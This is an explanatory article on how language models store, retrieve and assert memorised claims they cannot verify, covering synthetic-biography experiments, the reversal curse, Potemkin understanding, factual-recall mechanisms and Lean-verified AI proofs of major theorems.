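# How language models represent and assert memorised claims they cannot verify

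## What does it mean to assert a claim one cannot verify?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous quantity of human text, so they can state many things they have never derived or checked. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. According to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book in 1637. Nobody published a valid proof until Andrew Wiles did in 1995, and his 129 pages took months to verify. A chatbot asked whether the theorem is true answers "yes" almost at once, without going through any of those pages.

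Most people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem cannot verify its proof, and to a degree the same is true of specialists. The Day quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as believing that "no human, alive or dead, knows all the details of the proof". In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says the argument takes several thousand pages when written out in full. Yet in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he says he is 99.9% sure that the proof is sound, and he reports that most number theorists are 100% sure. They trust colleagues who checked the parts. So asserting something one has not verified is not wrong in itself. But while we know roughly what a mathematician's assertion rests on, we have to look at how a language model produces an answer to learn what its assertion rests on.

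### Weights, activations and written reasoning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a fixed series of layers, and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The *weights* are the function's settings, often billions of them, and they stay the same for every text. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the function computes, which change with the text.

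During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, which researchers call *parametric knowledge* to distinguish it from information in the prompt or an outside source. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. "Fermat's Last Theorem is true" becomes a likely sentence because people wrote it often. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller body of material, such as conversations in which human raters preferred some answers to others. This turns a text predictor into an assistant and pushes it towards accurate answers.

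A language model produces each word with one run through its layers, and every run has the same limited length. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this limit matters by describing reasoning as a search. The search computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x) from a problem x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. It chooses each step based on the previous state and stops at the first state sₖ that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. The number of steps, k, isn't known in advance. In one run, a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out a fixed sequence of steps, but it can't continue until the problem is solved.

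*Chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, gets round this limit because every word the model writes becomes input for the next run. In an idealised setting, a model that writes t words can carry out any computation that takes a simple abstract computer t steps. Working through a proof of several thousand pages takes a great many steps, so a model that immediately answers "yes" about Fermat's theorem has not worked through the proof.

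Researchers can also inspect the activations directly with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that is often just a weighted sum with a cut-off. They feed the model statements already known to be true or false, record the activations for each, and fit the probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. They may represent truth itself, or something that usually accompanies it, such as how often people repeat the statement.

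### Three failures under one name

"The model cannot verify what it asserts" can mean that the model cannot explain what the claim means, that it cannot derive the claim, or that the claim is an arbitrary fact that no reasoning could confirm.

To *unpack* a claim is to say it in other words, draw its consequences and apply it to new cases. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They also ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. One notion of belief in their paper builds the requirement in. A model believes p, in this demanding sense, only if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, believes everything that follows from p,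 and believes nothing that implies p is false. Presumably no human being meets that standard either, and a looser definition in the paper counts only the relevant consequences and asks only that the model probably gets them right. But some such requirement seems right, since a sentence that affects nothing else a model produces is more like a slogan than a belief. (People have these too. The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls a belief whose content the believer only half understands "semi-propositional".)

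A model can understand a claim without being able to derive it. It might explain Fermat's Last Theorem to a schoolchild, and conclude that anyone who reports positive whole numbers with a¹⁷ + b¹⁷ = c¹⁷ has made a mistake, yet be unable to prove the theorem. Philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief are concerned with this gap between understanding a claim and having grounds for it. In the version of that definition that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models, a model must have some rationale for a claim, such as a chain of logical steps or a citation, but need not believe everything that follows from the claim.

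A stranger's birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, one that follows from no pattern, so one can only remember it or look it up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines this precisely for a large set of plausible statements, some true and some false. The statements are arbitrary if the true ones in the training text give no clue as to which of the others are true. In the strictest version, every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Arithmetic does follow a pattern, so a model can work out that 318 × 427 = 135,786 even if that fact was not in its training text. The paper calls such facts *systematic* and finds no statistical reason why a model must make things up about them.

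A claim can fail one of these tests and pass the others. Given a birthday, a model can work out how old the person will be next June and whether the date falls in winter, so it can unpack the claim, but it cannot confirm the date by reasoning. The model that answers "Hamburg" to the reworded question has failed to unpack a claim that anyone could check in an atlas. And a person who never studied number theory can run a proof-checking program on a theorem and learn that it is correct without knowing what it means.

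A single sentence sometimes contains both an arbitrary fact and a derivable one. Nwadike and colleagues discuss an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A person can work out that the argument is bad, but needs to have read somewhere that it is called "appeal to ignorance".

### Where an immediate answer comes from

If the "yes" about Fermat's theorem does not come from the proof, it must come from somewhere else, and an account from 2024 offers a plausible candidate: other people's answers. Encyclopaedias, textbooks and forum posts all contain statements about the theorem, and training has left traces of them in the weights. Fine-tuning for accuracy has given more influence to text that resembles reliable sources. The answer that comes out is then roughly the one that human writers favour, with each passage counting for more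 the closer it is to the question and the more trustworthy its source appears. As a toy formula:

score(A) = Σ relevance × reliability, summed over the passages that support answer A.

Suppose that fifty textbook passages call a theorem true, each with relevance 0.9 and reliability 0.8, and that two hundred jokes and crank posts call it false, each with relevance 0.3 and reliability 0.1. If each passage is weighted by its relevance times its reliability, "true" scores 36 and "false" scores 6, even though four times as many passages say "false". The numbers are invented, and no network calculates scores this neatly, but the example shows how a model could learn from human text without repeating whatever is most common in it.

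If a language model answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and is then asked why, it will write something about Wiles and elliptic curves that may well be accurate. But it writes this explanation after the answer, so the explanation did not cause the answer. When a model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning can determine its conclusion, though the model does not always follow it.

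The 2024 account rejects the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a popular dismissal since 2021, even for immediate answers. Unlike a parrot, which copies a speaker, the model pools the judgments of many people. Pooled judgments are often more accurate than those of most contributors, as with averaged forecasts and betting markets. The model can also often explain what its statement means, but it does not evaluate the evidence at the moment it answers.

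The point about meaning seems the stronger of the two, because pooling cancels errors only when they point in different directions. Where nearly everyone who writes on a subject makes the same mistake, pooling reproduces it. The parrot label has since become a joke. Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who took him literally. The proof he was writing about is good evidence that models can do more than repeat, but not much evidence about one-word answers, since it took millions of lines of written work.

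Some of the account is admittedly speculative. It rested on no new experiments, and nobody fully understands how models arrive at their answers. It also allows that a model might evaluate a claim without writing anything down. The model might have something like an expert's trained intuition. It might also do a little reasoning within a single run. For example, it could determine whether Marie Curie was born before Gandhi by recalling two years and comparing them, even if no text ever made the comparison. Or the evaluation might have happened during training, if storing many related facts compactly led the weights to encode a conclusion that no document states. Models do answer simple sums they have never seen, so they cannot rely only on a vote among remembered passages. A model is unlikely to work through the proof of Fermat's theorem in any of these ways, but it might evaluate easier claims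 in one of them, and the answer alone does not show which one it used.

### What more time and better tools change

Whether a model can verify a claim depends on the model, how long it may reason and what tools it has. In 2024, models could not justify Fermat's Last Theorem with correct reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete proof that the company's model, Claude, had written in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument down to the axioms of mathematics. It has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard compiled it, ran the comparison tool and found that it checks out. He wrote on Xena that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing", because it follows the early literature on the proof and nearly everyone in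 the field was already convinced.

One could still call that elaborate recall, since the argument was in print. This objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. It was open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement that he found it "working with Claude".

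The developers and users of Lean and of its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement in the library, and it does express the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with the statement in the library and found them identical. This guards against a flawless proof of something slightly different.
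- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude's work over a period of months, and doubts that current AI could have managed without him. Verifying the claim required a mathematician, a model and a set of proof checkers working together.

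The Lean check also did not depend on anyone understanding the whole argument, which would fill more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof ought to give people insight. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had described the same problem in October, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates, and apparently no human yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but the Lean check answers the narrower question of whether the claim is true.

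Even so, models still give quick answers to quick questions. If someone asks the Claude that spent 11 days on Fermat's theorem for a one-word verdict on it, the model produces that word in a single pass through its weights, as Claude did in 2024. A model whose training text stops before November 2026 will probably answer that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved, which was correct when the text was written. A web search would correct the answer in seconds.

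Better reasoning barely helps a language model work out a stranger's birthday. It might shift the odds a little, since births are somewhat more common in some months than in others, but it can't identify which of the 366 possible dates is right. The model must either have retained the date from its training text or have a register of births or somebody to ask. If it answers without any of these, it is guessing, and theorists have derived lower bounds on how often such guesses must be wrong.

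## Do models store statements they cannot use?

There is no laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy", though it sounds like one. Electron microscopes make images with beams of electrons, and *scanning* electron microscopy is a standard way of using one. "Vegetative" describes the growth of plants, or bacteria that are growing rather than dormant as spores. Together the terms don't describe any method, so if a paper says a team used it to examine a sample, readers can't tell what the team did. A language model that produces the phrase has very probably learned it from existing text.

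Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn scientific papers, reports that in November 2022 a Russian chemist who investigates fraud under a pseudonym flagged the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who does similar detective work, suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" in the left column is opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read the scanned page straight across would join them. A translation error probably contributed. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, note that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and that two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing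 it.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which language models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and looking at how they continued the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training text and identified CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

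This test shows that the phrase is in the weights and that the model produces it in the right context, but not that GPT-4o would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a biologist. Training rewards a model for predicting what a text contains, including any scanning errors.

People can also supply a meaning for the phrase. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used it, a spokesperson replied that the journal's editor considered it "a way of conveying 'electron microscopy of vegetative structures'". The sample was bacterial cellulose made from date syrup, which isn't really a vegetative structure, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction. It is easy to make up a plausible explanation for a phrase afterwards, so asking a model to explain its words doesn't settle whether it had stored anything meaningful. Knowing exactly what text the model was trained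 on would help.

### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used a program to invent 100,000 people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city of work. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her birth city is an arbitrary fact because the program chose it at random.

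In the basic experiment, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch on only these biographies, going through the full set 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", to teach it what such questions mean. Finally, they asked it the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies, but not on questions and answers about them.

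The model could recite the biographies. Given the text up to the point where a fact began, it predicted the start of the fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Birth dates raised this average considerably. The model got them right 33% of the time because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better. The model had learned the question format, since after full fine-tuning it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly.

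What helped was to describe the same people in more than one way. The facts stayed the same throughout:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about people in the second half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

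To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li fitted simple classifiers to the model's activations at various points in a biography and tried to read off facts that the text had not yet reached. With a single biography per person, a classifier looking for Anya's employer did barely better than guessing until the word just before "Meta Platforms", where it became almost perfect. So the model had not linked the employer to Anya. It had linked the employer to the whole run of text that came before, roughly "born on 2 October 1996, from Princeton, studied communications at MIT, therefore Meta". A question that supplies only her name doesn't contain that run of text, and nothing sets off the memory. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts from the name alone. (Where in the network such links sit is a separate question.)

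This is a very clear case of a statement that a model stores and cannot use, but the conditions are unusual. People write about Abraham Lincoln in thousands of different ways, so a model trained on the web already sees facts about him reworded. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewording the biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, substantially improved answers about people with only one biography. When they mixed questions into the training from the beginning, instead of adding them at the end, the model reached 86.6% accuracy with a single biography per person. The result is most worrying for facts that appear on the web only once, though a model that has seen many well-documented people may do better than 9.7% on those.

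### What a model can do with a fact it has

Answering a question like "Where was Anya born?" is the simplest use of a stored fact. In Part 3.2 of the series, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li used models trained on the reworded and shuffled biographies, which could recall almost everyone's birth date and main subject. They then tested the models on simple tasks that required using these facts.

One question was whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. The answer is yes, because she was born in October, month 10. For another set of questions, the experimenters gave each of 100 academic subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Anya studied communications, which scored 28, and another invented person, Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, studied music, which scored 99, so Anya's subject is 71 points less lucky than Sabrina's. The models practised on questions about up to 50,000 people,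 and answered either immediately or after writing down the facts they needed, such as "Communications; Music".

| Question, after practice on 50,000 people | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts down first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is her birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
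| How much luckier is one subject than the other? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% accuracy in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to sort twelve months into odd and even. With 10,000 people to practise on, it still got a quarter of the answers wrong. When comparing luckiness, the model did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million practice examples. Teaching a model to write the facts down first did not much improve its answers when it then had to answer without writing them down.

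Writing the fact down nearly removes the difficulty. After practice on 10,000 people, the model wrote down the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and otherwise had an even chance of being right, it would score 91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5%. It actually scored 94.2%, so most of its remaining mistakes came from recalling the wrong month, not from misjudging a correct one.

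Some models could give Anya's full date of birth but not the year alone. In the American format, the year comes after the month and day, and the models apparently had to produce those first. When given all the facts about Anya and asked for her first name, the models were almost never right.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried similar questions on GPT-4, using about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 could state the birth dates 99% of the time. Asked directly to compare two people's birth dates, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time, close to chance, for those born between 1900 and 1910. Writing the dates out first fixed this too. So a model that says, without written working, that Marie Curie was born before Gandhi may have compared two remembered years, but GPT-4 was not good at such comparisons. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on examples like these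 in May 2024.

### Facts that run in one direction

The model can't get from Anya's facts to her name because of the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *The Reversal Curse*, where they fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented claims such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They wrote each claim in 30 different ways, but kept the name and the description in the same order. Given a description, GPT-3 supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time if the claim had put the description first, and 0% of the time if it had put the name first. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so the failure wasn't just due to a poor prompt.

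Rewording Anya's biography had made its facts usable, but 30 rewordings did not help here because none of them reversed the order. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that models could name their invented people from facts about them only if the training text had put some of those facts before the name.

"Fido is a dog" does not imply "a dog is Fido", so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal task by relations. The training text states that A stands in relation R to B, and the question asks for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. If R is "has as mother", then R⁻¹ is "has as child". In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify a parent 79% of the time. For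 the pairs it got right, it could name the child 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

The celebrity result is weaker evidence than the result with invented claims. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals (though Llama models without any such training showed the same asymmetry). Most people would also do worse on the second question, because Mary Lee Pfeiffer is not famous. But people can reverse a statement they have just been told, and GPT-4 can do the same when the claim is in its prompt. The model can therefore make the inference, but has trouble when it must retrieve the claim from its weights.

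Much of the work since these experiments has tried to fix the problem they found. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that training on more text would not be enough, because most facts are rare even across the whole internet. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly.

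But a model that answers both questions may not be drawing on a single stored fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, which also reduces the reversal curse. This training helped only if it had made the model predict the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' activations showed little sign of one representation that served both directions. They looked more like two separate entries, "Tom Cruise → mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer → son". If that's right, the training reduces the reversal curse partly by making the model memorise each fact twice.

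Models also have difficulty combining two facts. Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Ben is Ana's instructor and that Carla is Ben's teacher. Asked who teaches Ana's instructor, it often can't produce "Carla" without first writing "Ben". Researchers call this the *two-hop curse*. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes it to how fine-tuning stores new facts. Fine-tuning stores "Ben" in a form the model can give as an answer, but the second step needs a form the model can use to look up facts about Ben. When the experimenters wrote facts into the weights in this second form, the model combined them with other facts more often than it combined facts it already knew. Changing the network can also help. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), models that run a text through the same layers several times before producing a word needed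 fewer examples to learn to combine facts about instructors and teachers.

Storage can't be the whole explanation, however. Part 4.2 of the series that introduced Anya, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), includes a test that requires no memorised facts. The prompt gives three birth years, adds three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and asks for a birth year that takes two steps to find. Models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion words and pieces of words, had to answer immediately. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest models reached about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when the experimenters added a few hundred words of background text. Taking two steps in a single run was therefore hard for these models even when the prompt contained all the facts. Eight billion weights is small by current standards, and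 bigger models presumably do better.

### Defining a concept and using it

A concept such as a haiku or a dominant strategy is a rule that, unlike a fact such as Anya's birthday, covers cases no one has written about yet, so a model can't apply it just by recalling answers it has read. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

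Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant string of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short exam can be enough to test whether they understand. For example, somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must agree with it everywhere, and if removing any question from S would break that guarantee. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation is wrong somewhere else.

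In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produces words that don't rhyme. When then asked whether those words rhyme, it answers that they don't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used the definition of a concept as its keystone, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then set three kinds of task:

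- classifying: deciding whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme;
- generating: producing an example under given constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a dominant strategy;
- editing: changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, such as completing a haiku with a missing section.

The published *potemkin rates* were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but classifying had the lowest error rate of the three. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification to make a rate of 1 mean "no better than guessing". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The researchers did not rescale the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% of the answers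 were wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models agreed with themselves. They had a model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases (a rate of 0.64, again doubled). O3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, did so in 2% of cases or fewer. But DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied concepts, getting 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

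In an automated version of the test, a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and then marks its own answers. Every mismatch counts as a misunderstanding. The overall rate was 0.62, which corresponds to a mismatch in 31% of cases, and the researchers describe it as a lower bound. Some of these mismatches don't look conceptual. In one, Claude works out correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then fails to endorse this answer. This may be a counting error, since someone who understands what a cousin is can still lose count of the generations.

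Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a theorem has exact conditions. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) translated a Chinese algebra textbook into English, partly so that models were less likely to have seen its exercises. When GPT-4o failed an exercise, they asked it to describe the concept behind it, and it usually did so correctly. One such concept was the rational root theorem, by which if a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the coefficient of the highest power. For example, 2x − 3 = 0 has the solution 3/2, and 3 divides −3 while 2 divides 2. GPT-4o could state the theorem, but when an exercise swapped the numerator and denominator, which makes the claim false (3 does not divide 2), it proceeded as if they had not been swapped.

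Gao and colleagues found this gap by reading cases and do not give a count, and they looked only at exercises that GPT-4o had already failed. They also measured something related in smaller models by shuffling the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% correctly, but got only 45.9% right in all four of the orders tried. Part of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 74.3% chance each time would get all four right only 31% of the time, while a model that either knew an answer or didn't would do so 74.3% of the time. Qwen2-Math-7B fell in between, so it knew some of the answers regardless of the order of the options and was lucky with others.

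### When the advanced question is easier than the basic one

Someone who can multiply 3 by 3 can normally add 3 and 3. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used this idea to look for answers with nothing underneath them. They took 4,118 school mathematics questions with the records of 18,066 real students, and used a state curriculum to work out which questions test skills that other questions depend on. If Pre(q) is the set of prerequisites of question q, and K is the set of questions that a learner answers correctly, then the learner's score for q is

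|Pre(q) ∩ K| / |Pre(q)|,

which is the share of the prerequisites that the learner also gets right. They calculated it only for questions that the learner had answered correctly.

The best of eight models, a Qwen3 model, answered 92.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for the students. But it got every prerequisite right for only 48.16% of its correct answers, compared with 72.7% for the students and 31.07% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

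Getting every prerequisite right is a harsh standard when a question has 16 of them on average. A learner who gets 92.5% of questions right, with the mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 right only about 29% of the time. Average scores are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84.0% of all questions correctly, and 84.9% of the prerequisites of the questions it had got right, so its success on a harder question barely helped predict whether it could solve the easier ones. The students answered 79.6% of all questions correctly, and 93.6% of the prerequisites of the questions they had got right.

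This looks like a real difference between the models and the students, but there are other explanations to rule out. A language model assigned the skills to the questions, and it was right for 317 of the 400 the researchers checked, though the gap was about the same size on those 317. Perfect scores would also have been easier for students if they had attempted only some of each question's prerequisites. Finally, 84% seems low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on school mathematics. If some of its "mistakes" came from awkward translations or strict marking of fill-in answers, they would fall on easy and hard questions alike and produce this pattern.

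### Does misuse mean that nothing is there?

The weakest part of the Potemkin argument is its assumption that nobody who had a concept could make the models' mistakes. Without that assumption, a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it may have stored more than the words. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard types of problem. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding application questions to the keystone, which improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and did not give the tasks to a comparison group. Without human scores, figures such as 27.5% or 40% are hard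 to interpret. Even the students in the study by Cui and colleagues had missed at least one prerequisite for more than a quarter of their correct answers.

The failure may also lie in retrieval. If a model can't immediately say whether Anya's birth month is even-numbered, but can after writing "October", it has the month stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) extends this to questions that don't require multiple steps. Letting models reason before answering these questions produced correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation, regardless of what the models wrote, and some came from writing down related facts, which made the right one easier to retrieve. However, making up a fact while reasoning makes a wrong final answer more likely. So a failure to answer immediately is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

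Training can also help a model use a concept. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B on quizzes about the concepts in their textbook, showing it the relevant concept whenever all its attempts failed. When tested without these reminders on the textbook's 140 exercises, its score rose from 46.4% to 55.7%, a difference of 13 exercises. Some of this modest gain may come from new learning rather than better use of what the model already knew.

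Most of the models in these experiments are also out of date. The Potemkin results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other models of their generation. Claude has since written its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean rejects any step that misapplies a definition. Lean could also catch mistakes along the way, so the proof doesn't show that Claude applies definitions correctly at the first attempt, but a system that knew only the wording of its definitions could not have finished it. The prerequisite test includes a model from 2026 and suggests, subject to the reservations above, that newer models can still be inconsistent.

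Retrieval explains DeepSeek-R1's results least well. The model could define the concepts and could write the definitions out before answering, but it still got about half of its edits wrong. Some of those edits may have been hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, language models read text as pieces of words, which makes it harder for them to count the syllables of a haiku. A useful next step would be to give the same edits to people who can define a haiku and see how many they get right.

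## How does a stored claim become an answer?

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" and continues with "Apple". The prompt contains a subject, "Beats Music", and a relation, "is owned by", and the model has to supply the missing attribute.

Every layer of the network adds to each word's list of activations in two ways. The layer's *attention* block copies information from earlier words to later ones. Its *feed-forward* block then processes each word on its own. If x is the list for one word, layer l computes

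x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) comes from the attention block and m(l) from the feed-forward block. The model predicts the next word from the list at the last word of the prompt, "by". Anything the weights hold about Beats Music must therefore get to "by", and only attention can carry it there.

### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how a stored claim becomes an answer in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They took about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, disabled parts of the network, and measured how much worse the model's answers became.

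The early layers add associations to the subject, and these build up at its last word. When Geva and colleagues translated the activations for "Iron Man" into vocabulary, the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, almost half of a subject's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia text about it. The feed-forward blocks add most of these associations. Disabling ten early feed-forward blocks in a row cut the share by about 88%, while disabling attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

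Meanwhile, attention carries the relation to the last word. When the experimenters blocked the last word's attention to the words that express the relation, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%.

In somewhat higher layers, attention picks out the attribute. Blocking attention from the last word to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention block in GPT-2 made a contribution whose top word was already the final answer. At the subject, that word ranked only about 1,000th on average. So the activations at "Music" point towards a great many things, including "Apple", and "is owned by" singles it out.

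The lookup starts from a name, which helps explain some failures of recall. The model trained on one biography per invented person, for example, had not linked employers to names. The order of the steps may also explain why models have trouble combining two facts in a single run. By the time the upper layers have found that Ana's instructor is Ben, the run has already passed the early layers that would look up facts about Ben.

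### What later work changed

The order of the steps has held up well. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it by transplanting activations between prompts. One prompt asked for the capital of France and another for its language. If moving the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the first makes the model answer "French", those activations already carry the relation. If activations from a prompt about the capital of Japan make it answer "Tokyo", they carry the particular answer too. In four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, the transplanted relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the transplanted country did. The country was already available at its own word, where transplanting activations in early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, but it hadn't yet reached the last word. Partway through the layers, the activations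 at the last word seem to hold something like "name a capital" without "Paris".

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single place in the network. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before a model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the other layers the activations for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". They tried 2,000 prompts on each of two models with 8 billion weights. Most subjects needed several layers, and these were not always adjacent. A third of the sets in Llama 3.1 skipped at least one layer, as did 79% of those in Qwen3.

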